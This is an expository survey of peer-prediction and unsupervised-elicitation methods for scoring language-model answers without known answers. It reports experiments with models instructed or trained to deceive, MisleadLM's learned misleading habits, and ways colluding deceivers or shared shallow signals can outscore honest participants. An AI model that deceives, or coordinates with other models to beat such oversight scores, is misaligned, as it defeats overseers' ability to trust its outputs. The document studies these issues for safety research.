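Moderate disagreement does less harm. If the two camps put the share of good papers at 70% and 30%, a reviewer who sees "bad" expects most colleagues to say "bad" too, whichever camp she belongs to. The experts' average forecast then moves towards her belief when she is honest, so honesty is her best reply. This result depends mainly on whether the reviewers' evidence outweighs their differences of opinion, and little on the size of the pool.

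### A designer who knows everyone's beliefs

Economists have another way to handle different priors. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how to set rewards for AI agents whose goals and abilities the designer doesn't know. In one of their examples, agents report on themselves and the designer checks each report against the other agents' reports.

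Each agent has a type, which describes what it can do, what it wants and what it believes about the other agents. The agents report their types and then act. The priors behind their beliefs can differ as much as they like, but the designer must know what each possible type believes. He can then turn a report into a forecast of the other agents' reports, much as the editor does in the 2005 method. If agent i reports the type r and the others report r′, the agent gets

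Λ [ 2β(r′) − Σ β(x)² ] − u

where β is the belief that goes with type r, and the sum runs over all combinations of types x that the others might report. The bracket is the Brier score of that belief. The multiplier Λ is any positive number the designer chooses, and u is the benefit that an agent of type r would get from the actions taken. Subtracting u leaves an honest agent with no stake in the actions themselves. If an agent takes an action outside the designer's plan, it gets minus infinity.

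Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can use this to implement any plan the agents can carry out, provided there are at least two agents, finitely many types, and no two types of one agent with the same beliefs about the others. An agent who lies loses at least Λd, where d is the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs. The gain from lying is limited because u and the agent's true benefit differ by at most some fixed amount M. Any Λ of at least M/d therefore makes honesty optimal. A large Λ would be expensive with human agents, but a machine's reward can be just a number.

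Their numerical example has two agents and two equally likely states of the world, 0 and 1. In state 1, both agents are of type H. In state 0, one of them, chosen at random, is of type L and the other of type H. Each agent chooses action 0 or 1 and always prefers 1, while the designer wants both actions to match the state. An agent of type H thinks the other is H with probability 2/3, and an agent of type L is sure of it. With Λ = 1, the expected Brier scores are:

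| True type | Reports H | Reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| L | 7/9 | 1 |

Either type gains 2/9 by being honest. The designer then knows the state, which is 1 exactly when both agents report H, and he always gets the actions he wants.

This method would solve Chloe's problem. A designer who knew that she thinks nine papers in ten are good would score her against a forecast based on her own prior, and she would have no reason to lie. But the designer has to know what every type believes. Bergemann and colleagues draw the same contrast with the work of Qiu and colleagues, who use an expert to supply the probabilities because their designer doesn't have them. If two types have the same beliefs, neither approach can tell them apart by their forecasts. Zhang and Chen proved that this limit holds for payments in general.

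Honesty is also not the only equilibrium in the example with two types. Suppose one agent always reports L and the other always reports H, whatever their types. The first gets a score of 1 and would get 7/9 if it switched to H. The second gets 1/9 and would get −1 if it switched to L. Neither gains by switching, so this is also an equilibrium. With these reports, the designer always concludes that the state is 0, and he is wrong half the time.

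## Tests on language models

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on 37,079 exam questions with known answers. The scoring never uses those answers, but they can be used afterwards to check whether the scores track the truth. The questions come from public test sets and cover 85 subjects, including geometry, virology and moral disputes. The models answer in their own words, even when the original question was multiple choice.

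### How a model acts as expert

The forecasts are the probabilities that a language model gives to the target's text, as in the method of Lu and colleagues. The expert's prompt describes two students who answer questions without seeing each other's work. It includes three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with the source's answer and a space for the target's. The organiser fills the space with the target's answer and adds up the log-probabilities of that answer's tokens to get the improved forecast's score. The organiser scores the initial forecast the same way, but leaves the source out of the prompt. The source's score is the improved forecast's score minus the initial forecast's.

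The earlier answers show the expert how the target tends to write, which supplies some of the knowledge that the theory puts into the prior. But the source's earlier answers appear only in the longer prompt, so the difference between the forecasts measures the help from four of the source's answers, only one of which answers the question being scored.

The score also depends far more on the reasoning than on the final answer, because a response can be up to 512 tokens long and the final answer takes up only a few of them. If two participants reach the same answer through different reasoning, seeing one response may not help the expert much in predicting the other.

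### Repairing a model trained to deceive

The training experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size). Three copies answered the questions normally, and a fourth had instructions to give false but extremely convincing answers. Qiu and colleagues also had a model remove any caveat that revealed an answer was false, because the expert could otherwise have used these caveats to recognise the deceptive copy. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each participant.

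Qiu and colleagues first damaged the 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they assembled 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer, and applied direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. The undamaged model answered 50.80% of the questions correctly. Deceptive training produced models with accuracies of 43.10%, 37.45% and 34.24%. The recovery of the best and the worst of these was:

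| Accuracy after deceptive training | Accuracy after peer prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 43.10% | 47.70% | 60% |
| 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues describe this as recovering most of the drop, which is true but generous.

A comparison experiment replaced the peer prediction scores with grades from a judge model, which reads one answer at a time and gives it a whole number from 1 to 10. One judge was SmolLM-135M itself, and the other was Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times larger. Training on either judge's grades restored less accuracy than training on the peer prediction scores. The plot of these results gives no numerical values for the judges' curves, so the ranking is clearer than the exact margins.

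Three of the four participants in the recovery experiment were honest copies of the same model, so a score that only identified the odd copy would have produced mostly useful pairs. Success didn't require identifying the best of several honest attempts, which is what a developer would want the score to do. The method restored ability that the model already had, but there is no sign that it added any, and training an undamaged Llama model on the scores had little effect on its accuracy.

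Qiu and colleagues also take the result as evidence that the scores withstand optimisation pressure, meaning that a model trained to raise them won't find ways to do so without being truthful. This experiment is a weak test of that, because all the answers existed before training began, so the model could not try new answers on the expert and keep whatever scored well. A model that could do so for thousands of rounds would be much more likely to find the weaknesses of a 135-million-parameter expert. With another expert, Qwen2.5-0.5B, deceptive training also lowered the average score and peer prediction training also raised it, which is some reassurance.

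### Telling honest answers from deceptive ones

In each of the main deception tests, the participants are two to 16 copies of one model (Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma2-27B). They differ only in their instructions, so ability can't explain any difference in their scores. The expert is one of six models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues measure how well a participant's score predicts whether it was honest. They fit a logistic regression, which converts a score into a probability of honesty, and calculate its cross-entropy loss. The loss is the log score with the sign reversed, averaged over all cases, so lower is better. If half the participants are honest, always predicting a 50% chance of honesty gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Predictions made with 80% confidence that are right 80% of the time have a loss of about 0.500.

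Surprisingly, the loss falls as the expert gets smaller relative to the participants, which Qiu and colleagues call inverse scaling. With a judge, the loss rises instead. Relying on the judge's grades is worse than guessing when the participants are 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still works when they are more than 100 times the expert's size.

Three details weaken the finding. First, only the 27-billion-parameter participants were more than 100 times larger than an expert, and in one version of the analysis, which replaces raw scores with the benefit of honest reporting, their loss never falls much below 0.60, about as good as a signal that is right 71% of the time. Second, the two smallest experts belong to the SmolLM family and the other four to the Qwen2.5 family, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from the difference between families. Third, the smallest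 judges are very easy to beat. A judge with 360 million parameters gave both honest and deceptive answers an average of more than 9 out of 10 in every subject, so it failed more because it couldn't grade answers at all than because the deceptive ones fooled it.

Scores predicted honesty better when the group of participants was larger. In a larger group, each participant's score is an average over more targets, so chance affects it less. The improvement depends on deceptive participants not dominating the group.

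Adding experts also helped, but only with the right weights. Qiu and colleagues combined up to six experts and compared each combination with its best single member. The best method weighted each expert by the inverse of its size, so the 135-million-parameter expert counted 52 times as much as one with 7 billion parameters. With these weights, the combination explained only about four percentage points more of the variation in honesty than its best member did. With some other weightings, it did worse than its best member.

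They read both trends as support for their second theorem, which is about large pools. The trends go in the predicted direction, but the theorem needs pools of thousands. It also concerns a rule that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms, while these combinations add up weighted log-probabilities.

A group made up of copies of one model is artificial, so Qiu and colleagues also tested a group that mixed Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with honest and deceptive versions of each. Another mixed group included MisleadLM, a model that nobody had told to deceive. It had picked up misleading habits from ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. Weaker experts again did better in these tests. The test with MisleadLM is the most valuable evidence on deception, because a developer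 is more likely to meet a model like it than one instructed to lie.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An honest answer can still be wrong, and Llama-3.1-8B is wrong about half the time on these questions. Whether the scores also track quality is therefore a separate matter. To find out, Qiu and colleagues had the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 answer all the questions, with Mistral-7B as the expert. The larger versions tended to get higher scores. The correlation between average score and accuracy varied enormously by subject:

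| Subjects | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Each data point appears to be one model's result in one subject, since the two overall figures are based on 123 and 132 points, which add up to 255, or three models times 85 subjects. Such a correlation can be high simply because scores are higher in subjects that models find easy. To remove this problem, Qiu and colleagues also compared the models two at a time, and found that a larger gap in score tends to go with a larger gap in accuracy.

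The method works better on questions that call for reasoning than on those that call for knowledge. That seems natural when the score depends mostly on the text of the argument, because a derivation gives the expert more to predict from than an answer about a date or a capital city, which contains little beyond one fact. But this doesn't explain why the correlation for general knowledge is strongly negative. An organiser who used the scores there would tend to prefer the less accurate results.

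The choice of expert also matters. The correlation between scores and correctness is 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Both correlations are weak, and the second has the wrong sign. So scores can separate honest from deceptive answers fairly well and still be poor at predicting which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues advise organisers to try several experts on questions with known answers and keep the one that works best. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the checking that the method was meant to avoid, and an expert chosen on checkable questions may not work on the others. Computing time is less of an obstacle. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter participants on the whole set with a 7-billion-parameter expert took 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a judge of the same size to grade one participant.

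### Why a weaker expert might do better

Qiu and colleagues explain inverse scaling with a courtroom analogy. The expert is a juror who has to predict what a defendant (the target) will say, with help offered by an informant (the source). A juror who can work out the case alone has little use for the informant, but one who can't has to rely on him. An honest informant then makes her predictions much better and a dishonest one makes them much worse, so the two informants' scores are further apart and the dishonest one is easier to spot.

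The paper-review example bears this out. Chloe's honest report is worth about half as much to an expert who has read the paper as to one who hasn't, and Chloe loses less by reversing it. The same calculation can be done for an expert of any accuracy, with Bob and Chloe still right 80% of the time:

| Accuracy of the expert's own verdict | Value of an honest report | Gap between honest and reversed reports |
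|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.066 | 0.271 |
| 60% | 0.062 | 0.258 |
| 70% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| 80% | 0.034 | 0.153 |
| 90% | 0.013 | 0.067 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

An expert who knows for certain whether the paper is good learns nothing from Chloe, because Chloe's mistakes are unrelated to Bob's. The expert therefore can't use this method to tell whether Chloe is honest, although she could check directly whether Chloe is right.

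In the example, the wider gap helps because the scores don't become proportionally noisier. The gap is 0.77 times the standard deviation of an honest reviewer's score when the expert has no information, and 0.59 times when she is right 80% of the time.

But the expert in the top row, though ignorant, knows the prior and draws exactly the right conclusion from Chloe's report. A model with 135 million parameters knows little and also reasons badly, and it can hardly follow a proof in abstract algebra. Bad reasoning should make it a worse expert, since an expert who learns nothing from what she is shown gives every source a score of zero. The example therefore suggests a trade-off between ignorance and competence, but it doesn't show which size of model should do best.

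The small expert may be relying on repeated text rather than reasoning. Honest copies of one model often use the same terms and intermediate numbers, and even a very weak model can learn that words in one answer are likely to recur in the next. The tests with mixed model families weaken this explanation but don't rule it out, because honest solutions to a mathematics problem share much of their text whoever writes them.

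The example also cannot explain the correlation of −0.16 with a larger expert. As an ideal expert improves, the advantage of honesty shrinks to zero but never becomes negative. The negative correlation must therefore come from something outside the theory, such as inconsistent forecasts or participants who share the same errors.

In their slides, Qiu and colleagues note that the expert must also share the participants' prior and reason as an ideal Bayesian. Rewarding a small model for accuracy can't make it share a large model's beliefs or reason as well as the large model does. Inverse scaling is best regarded as an experimental finding with a plausible partial explanation.

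The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and the code is public. No independent replication seems to have been published. The closest related evidence comes from a method that Qiu and colleagues list as future work in their slides.

### One model that predicts its own labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also reward answers for being predictable from one another, but they use one model for everything. The model has to label many claims as true or false, for instance "this solution to the problem is correct". Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for the set of labels with the highest value of

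U = α Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − contradictions

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, P is the model's own probability, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can guess each label after seeing the rest. The number of contradictions comes from a simple rule, such as that two different answers to one question can't both be true.

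Trying every combination of labels is impossible for a large set, so the search proceeds step by step:

1. It starts with about eight claims labelled at random.
2. It picks a claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. It repairs any contradictions this causes, choosing the consistent labels with the highest U.
4. It keeps the change if U has gone up. If U has gone down, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search continues.

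Wen and colleagues then train the model on the finished labels.

In the terms of the expert mechanisms, every label is both source and target, and the model that proposes the labels is also the expert. The sum contains only the improved forecast, with no initial forecast to subtract. This brings back the problem that everyone can do well by always giving the same answer. For example, if the model predicts each of the right labels with probability 0.9 for 50 pairs of claims of the form "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", the sum is 100 ln 0.9 = −10.5. If every claim is labelled "true" instead, the pattern soon makes the labels easier to predict, and a probability of 0.99 for each label raises the sum to −1.0.

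Subtracting the initial forecast would not be a safe fix for Wen and colleagues' method. The same search chooses all the labels, so it could raise U by choosing labels to which the model initially gives a low probability. Qiu and colleagues can subtract the forecast because a source has no influence on the target's answer.

The penalty for contradictions is meant to prevent this collapse, but it may be too weak on its own. With α at its usual starting value of 50, the right labels in the example score −527. The uniform labels score −50, minus 100 for the contradictions (the formula counts each of the 50 twice), and their total of −150 is still higher. The step that repairs contradictions therefore matters. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, the search almost always collapsed to a single label on a task of comparing two responses, but rarely on a task of judging whether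 answers were true.

A detail-free mechanism, whose editor knows nothing about the prior, can't distinguish honest reports from reports with the labels swapped. Wen and colleagues' method can favour the honest ones because its expert is a pretrained model that has already learned what the labels mean. For example, the model assigns "true" a higher probability than "false" as the label for the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying. This steers the search towards the ordinary meaning of the words.

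Wen and colleagues compared models trained on their labels with the same models trained on labels from other sources. The accuracies were:

| Task | Own labels | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label each) | 65.2% |
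| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

People scored only 60% on the blog posts, so the method drew out an ability that human labels could not have taught. Wen and colleagues also had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses by this method, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, a separate reward model rated this assistant as highly as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

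The results seemed too good to be true to Wen and colleagues, so they reran the experiments on a copy of the data with the correct labels deleted, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and another model. They also checked whether errors in the training data affected the model at all, and found that labels with the same number of errors, placed at random, gave clearly worse results. The errors in the method's labels probably follow the model's own judgments of what is correct, so they disrupt its training less than random errors do.

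Larger models did better with Wen and colleagues' method. In judging which answers are true, an 8-billion-parameter model fell moderately short of what correct labels would have achieved, while a 70-billion-parameter model roughly matched it. This is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' apparently opposite finding, because the two methods draw on different sources of knowledge. All the knowledge in Wen and colleagues' method has to come from the model that makes the predictions, whereas in peer prediction the participants provide it and the expert only has to respond to what they say.

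Peer prediction is designed to remove any gain a participant might get from lying, whereas Wen and colleagues take a model that nobody has yet trained to please or mislead anyone and look for what it already represents. Their method has no separate agent to give incentives to, and so no equilibrium in which honesty is the best reply. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) justifies the method differently. It treats the method, along with debate between models and several others, as a search for behaviour that is jointly likely under the pretrained model, and proves that such self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model is a good approximation to the process that generated the data. That condition plays much the same role as the correct prior in peer prediction, and is about as hard to check.

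### When something else is easier to predict

Wen and colleagues give one example where the method fails. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, then asked the model which was better without telling it the rule. The method did no better than guessing, because coherence could not lead the model to a private preference it had no reason to consider.

A more worrying case is when the model finds a coherent pattern that is the wrong one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built data sets to provoke this. They used a method in which a model's labels from one round serve as examples for the next, because it takes less compute than the related search by Wen and colleagues. Earlier work had found the two about equally accurate. They also tested methods that read a model's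 internal activity, and methods that train on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the model will then answer hard ones correctly.

One test paired each mathematics problem with a right and a wrong solution, and gave one of the two, at random, an irrelevant feature, such as extra exclamation marks, a different tense, or the support of a character in the prompt. Performance fell most for the features that stood out most. In another test, statements by politicians and other public figures could be sorted by accuracy or by political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy.

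Canavan and colleagues also varied the mix of examples. In real use, nearly all the computer commands that a monitor checks will be safe, so they trained some methods on sets in which 99% or all of the commands were safe. They also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to test whether a method would give confident predictions only for the mathematics. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges. Combining several predictors, or adding the easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

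Qiu and colleagues' tests contain no such planted features, but the results above are a reason to try them. An expert who predicts one answer from another will use whatever the two have in common, and when the score is based on whole pages of text, that could easily be something other than the truth.

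## Collusion, shallow agreement and knowledge that only one party has

The honesty theorems for the expert mechanisms are about whether one agent could gain by deviating alone. They also assume that each agent has only one signal, that this is the signal the editor wants, and that it helps predict another agent's signal. In practice, agents can deviate together, agree on a signal the editor didn't ask for, or know something that doesn't help predict anyone else's answer.

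### When several participants lie

Suppose four reviewers take part in the many-participant version, and half of all papers are good. The expert hasn't read the paper and takes every report at face value. A deceiver always reports the opposite of what she saw. If two reviewers are both honest or both deceivers, each one's report improves the forecast of the other's by 0.066 on average. If only one of them is honest, it worsens the forecast by 0.205. Adding up over three colleagues gives:

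| Deceivers among the four | Score of an honest reviewer | Score of a deceiver | Score of a deceiver who alone switches to honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.073 | −0.615 | 0.199 |
| 2 | −0.344 | −0.344 | −0.073 |
| 3 | −0.615 | −0.073 | −0.344 |

An organiser compares the two middle columns to rank the reviewers. A deceiver deciding whether to become honest compares her current score with the one in the last column. These comparisons can give different results. With two deceivers, the deceivers and honest reviewers tie, but either deceiver would gain 0.271 by switching. With three, the deceivers rank higher and have no reason to switch.

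Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion. They tested four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, instructing one, two or three of them to deceive. When the expert was Mistral-7B, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. When the expert was SmolLM-360M, the honest copies still scored higher than two deceivers, and the results against three were mixed. With this expert, a participant generally scored better by being honest than by deceiving, however many deceivers there were.

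The comparison that matters depends on how the organiser uses the scores. Qiu and colleagues use training pairs that compare different participants, so if a deceptive majority ranked higher, the model would learn to deceive. A trainer could instead take several answers from one participant and score each against the same other participants, which would rely on the comparison that held up better.

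The small expert's success may not be due to its size, because the two experts also come from different families. In another test, Qiu and colleagues paired one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, so that neither side had a majority. The honest copy scored higher on clearly more than half of the questions in 34 of 36 combinations of expert and participant. Qwen2.5-7B was a better expert than Mistral-7B, which is about the same size, for all six participant models, so Mistral may simply be a poor expert.

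The deceivers in these tests also had no chance to coordinate. Each received the same instruction and made up its own false answer. This put them at a disadvantage, because there are many ways to be wrong and their answers may not help to predict each other. A group that agreed on one false answer in advance would be harder to catch, but Qiu and colleagues did not test such a group.

They propose a large and diverse pool as a remedy, and suggest adding people to a pool of models. In their slides they compare the remedy to Byzantine fault tolerance, a computer network's ability to work correctly even when some of its members are faulty or malicious. But they call it an unsatisfying heuristic, and the example above shows why. The ranking there depends on the proportion of deceivers, so in a pool of a hundred it still flips at fifty.

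A bigger pool helps against conspirators who have to recruit one another. It helps little if many participants have the same reason to lie, as would copies of one model or different models that learned the same bad habit. The pool's diversity therefore matters more than its size. Results on Byzantine fault tolerance specify how many bad members a network can tolerate, but nobody has proved anything similar for the expert mechanisms.

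### Agreeing on something cheap

Participants can also agree without conspiring, if they all look at the same irrelevant thing. Suppose Bob and Chloe don't read the paper, and say "good" whenever its title has an even number of letters, which is true of half of all papers. An expert who knows that they always agree, but hasn't seen the title, gives Bob's "good" a probability of 0.5 at first and is certain of his verdict once she sees Chloe's. Her forecast improves by ln 2 = 0.693, about ten times the improvement from two honest reviewers.

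Subtracting the initial score works against reviewers who always say "good", but not against this strategy, because the verdicts vary from paper to paper. Schoenebeck and Yu's guarantee about total payments doesn't help either, because its proof assumes that each report is derived from the reporter's only signal, and here the reports come from a second signal.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that such signals are nearly always available. A student who grades an essay can see its length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. They prove that for any detail-free mechanism that works with three or more agents and uses only their reports, there are situations in which every agent is better off reporting a signal that takes little effort to observe than doing the work.

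Suppose the low-effort signals are related to one another exactly as the high-effort ones are. For example, each reviewer glances at the writing and judges it correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Their reports then have the same distribution as honest verdicts on the paper, so the reviewers earn the same average payment without reading it. This proof holds for any kind of payment, so it also applies to the expert mechanisms.

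Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown then consider a teacher who can have a trusted assistant grade some of the essays. When the assistant checks an essay, the teacher pays the student for agreeing with the assistant. For the unchecked essays, the teacher can either use peer prediction or pay a flat fee. They prove that, for a large class of methods, peer prediction requires at least as many checks as the flat fee and usually gives a weaker guarantee, even though it seems to make better use of the students' reports.

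In the paper example, a trusted colleague who is as accurate as the reviewers could read some of the papers. A reviewer earns $500 if her verdict on a checked paper matches his, and loses $500 if her verdict on another paper matches his verdict on a third. She averages $90 per checked paper if she reads the papers and zero if she judges them by their titles. Reading a paper costs her $10. If she receives a flat fee for unchecked papers, reading is worthwhile once the chance of a check exceeds 10/90, or about 11%, regardless of what the other reviewers do.

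If the editor now pays for unchecked papers by correlated agreement at the same rates, honest reviewers again average $90 per paper. Reviewers who all go by the title average $250, because they always match on the same paper and match on different papers only half the time. Reading then pays as well as following the title only if the colleague checks at least 68% of the papers, and most of that checking serves to undo an incentive that the peer payments created.

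Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had earlier used checks with flat pay in a large class for three years and report that this worked well, but their comparison doesn't settle the matter. It counts peer prediction as successful only if no other equilibrium is better for any agent, which makes sense if people reach the best-paying one. Honesty can be an equilibrium without any checks. There may also be nobody to check opinions about a debate, or answers to questions that are beyond any available judge.

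The comparison also doesn't extend automatically to the expert mechanisms, because it requires that agents would do at least as well from the low-effort signal even if the work took no effort. If Alice, the expert, has also seen the title, she is certain of Bob's report before she sees Chloe's. Chloe's report then doesn't improve her forecast, so all three get zero, whereas honest reviewers who each take every role once expect 0.068. Alice's knowledge removes the reward for following the title, but it would only partly remove the reward for following noisy impressions of the writing.

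### Paying only for what the cheap signal leaves out

A designer can deliberately do what Alice does here by accident. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) assumes that people who put in more effort know what less careful people will think. Someone who has graded an essay's argument can also guess the grade that a reader who only noticed the grammar would give. The method therefore lets graders report their superficial impressions along with their considered ones, and pays for each kind of information only to the extent that it adds to the kinds that take less effort.

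In their main example, an essay is long or short with equal probability, and this is unrelated to its merits. Good writing and good content go together in 80% of essays. A grader always sees the length correctly, judges the writing correctly with probability 0.9, and judges the content correctly with probability 0.7. Her signals carry the following amounts of information about a colleague's:

| What she examines | His view of the length | His view of the writing, given the length | His view of the content, given both | Total |
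|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length, writing and content | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

If the teacher pays for the total, a grader who ignores the content still gets nearly 99% of the full payment. If he pays only for the content column, she gets about a third. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate the cheapest weights that make the whole job worthwhile for the two most efficient graders out of ten. These weights are 424 per unit of information about content, 0.56 for writing, and almost zero for length.

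The weight of 424 makes individual payments vary widely. Suppose the teacher pays by the gain in log score, both graders liked the writing, and Alice liked the content too. She receives about 43 if Bob liked the content and loses about 73 if he didn't, although her average payment is only 5. Real graders might not tolerate such swings, which arise because so little of what two graders share concerns the content. For a single question, the teacher must also know in advance which signals take little effort to obtain.

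Lu and colleagues apply the same idea to written reviews by putting a synopsis of the paper in the language model's prompt. When the prompt includes the abstract, a lazy reviewer who knows nothing beyond the abstract earns no more than she would for an empty review. The guaranteed advantage of a careful review over a lazy one stays the same.

### Crowd workers who copy a language model

Language models have greatly improved the signals that workers can get with little effort. A worker paid to label data can ask a chatbot, and any colleague who does the same will tend to agree with her. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 40% of the workers on one summarising task used such a model. Software that detects machine-written prose doesn't help when workers answer by ticking a box.

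Their method changes correlated agreement in one respect. The requester first has a language model label the same questions. When he compares two workers' answers to different questions, he uses only questions to which the model gave the same label. For example, among online comments that the model labelled "toxic", a worker who copies a model with identical answers calls every one toxic. She therefore matches a fellow copier as often on different comments as on the same one, and her score is zero. Workers who judge for themselves disagree with the model on some comments, and they earn a positive score if they tend to disagree on the same ones.

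On average, honest workers' scores are proportional to

Σ P(z) Σ | P(x, y | z) − P(x | z) P(y | z) |

where z is the model's label, x and y are the two workers' labels, and the sums run over all labels. This is a conditional mutual information that uses absolute differences in place of logarithms.

The requester's model is rarely identical to the copier's, so the guarantee depends on how much the copied labels still have in common once the requester knows his own model's label. If they share almost nothing else with each other or with the truth, any form of cheating gains at most a small amount. A weaker condition is enough against lazy workers, who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. Given the requester's model's label, the labels of two honest workers must have more in common than those of two copiers, or of a copier and an honest worker.

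Zhang and colleagues checked these conditions with five models on two collections of human judgments. One contains 3,459 comments on political news, which five workers each labelled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The other contains 10,461 pairs of AI-written answers, and two ordinary labellers and two experts rated which answer in each pair was better. The strong condition failed, since even two runs of the same model had more in common than a third run could account for. The weak condition held when the requester and the copier used the same model. For the paired answers, GPT-4's labels had more in common with a person's than two experts' labels had with each other, but accounting for a separate set of GPT-4 labels reversed this.

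Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a genuine worker scored higher than a cheat. The figure in brackets is the 10th percentile of that chance across trials with different mixes of cheats.

| Task | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | With the model's labels |
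|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Better of two AI answers | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The change barely improves the average for comments, but it matters a great deal for the paired answers because ordinary correlated agreement sometimes ranked cheats above genuine workers. Labelling half of the questions by machine was nearly always enough to beat the ordinary method. A requester who doesn't know which model the cheats use can calculate a score for each candidate model and keep the lowest.

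The cheats in these trials were simulated, and the requester used the same model as the copiers, which is the favourable case. Zhang and colleagues say that an older statistical method for estimating each worker's error rates often does better when the cheats only guess or when each copies a different model. They also offer no defence against a worker who forms her own opinion and then blends it with the model's answer, though they consider this unrealistic.

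### Knowledge that nobody else shares

Filtering out what everyone knows does not solve the opposite problem, which arises when only one person knows a fact. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) studies a scheme that rewards two players according to how closely their answers agree. Its example is the ESP game, in which two people online earn points by typing the same word for a picture. The game collected labels for over a hundred million images. A player who recognises a woodcock may just type "bird", because the other player may not recognise it.

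Waggoner and Chen show that we should expect the scheme to produce "bird". Something is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Suppose the picture shows a woodcock, some other bird or a dog. Alice can tell all three apart, but Bob can only tell birds from dogs. When the picture shows a woodcock, the players have common knowledge that it shows a bird, but not which kind. For any question and any pattern of knowledge, the scheme has a strict equilibrium in which both players give the answer that is correct given their common knowledge. Waggoner and Chen also show that no mechanism without checks can guarantee a more informed answer unless its designer restricts what the players might know.

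The expert mechanisms need a reviewer's knowledge to be related to other people's knowledge, but it doesn't have to be common. They assume full support, so a reviewer who saw "good" can't rule out that her colleague saw "bad". Beyond the prior, nothing about the paper's quality is then common knowledge, yet honest verdicts are a strict equilibrium. Applied literally, Waggoner and Chen's result would rule this out, but they allow for restrictions like second-order stochastic relevance.

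The mechanisms also differ in how players might reason their way to an answer. Under the agreement scheme, Amanda thinks of her honest answer, then of her best reply to Ben's honest answer, then of her best reply to his best reply, and so on. Waggoner and Chen prove that this process reaches the common-knowledge answer if the question asks for an average. If it asks for the most likely outcome, the process can end with both players naming an outcome that they know is almost certainly false. In the expert mechanisms, the best reply to honesty is honesty, so players who reason this way keep their honest answers.

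A reasoner still earns nothing for reporting a fact that doesn't help predict anyone else's answer. If Chloe reports "woodcock" to an expert who is forecasting Bob's answer, the expert infers that Bob will say "bird", just as she would if Chloe had said "bird". Unlike in the ESP game, Chloe doesn't lose money by being precise, but she has no reason to look up the species.

Reporting a fact that only one party knows can lower her score if it leaves no room for something more predictable. Suppose a paper made a good impression on Chloe, but she alone checked the proof and found that it fails. If she can report only one word and says "bad", an expert who hasn't read the paper lowers Bob's chance of saying "good" to 0.32, although Chloe knows that it is 0.68. Being honest about the proof lowers her expected score by 0.271. In a written review she could mention both the good impression and the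 error, but mentioning the error would still earn her nothing.

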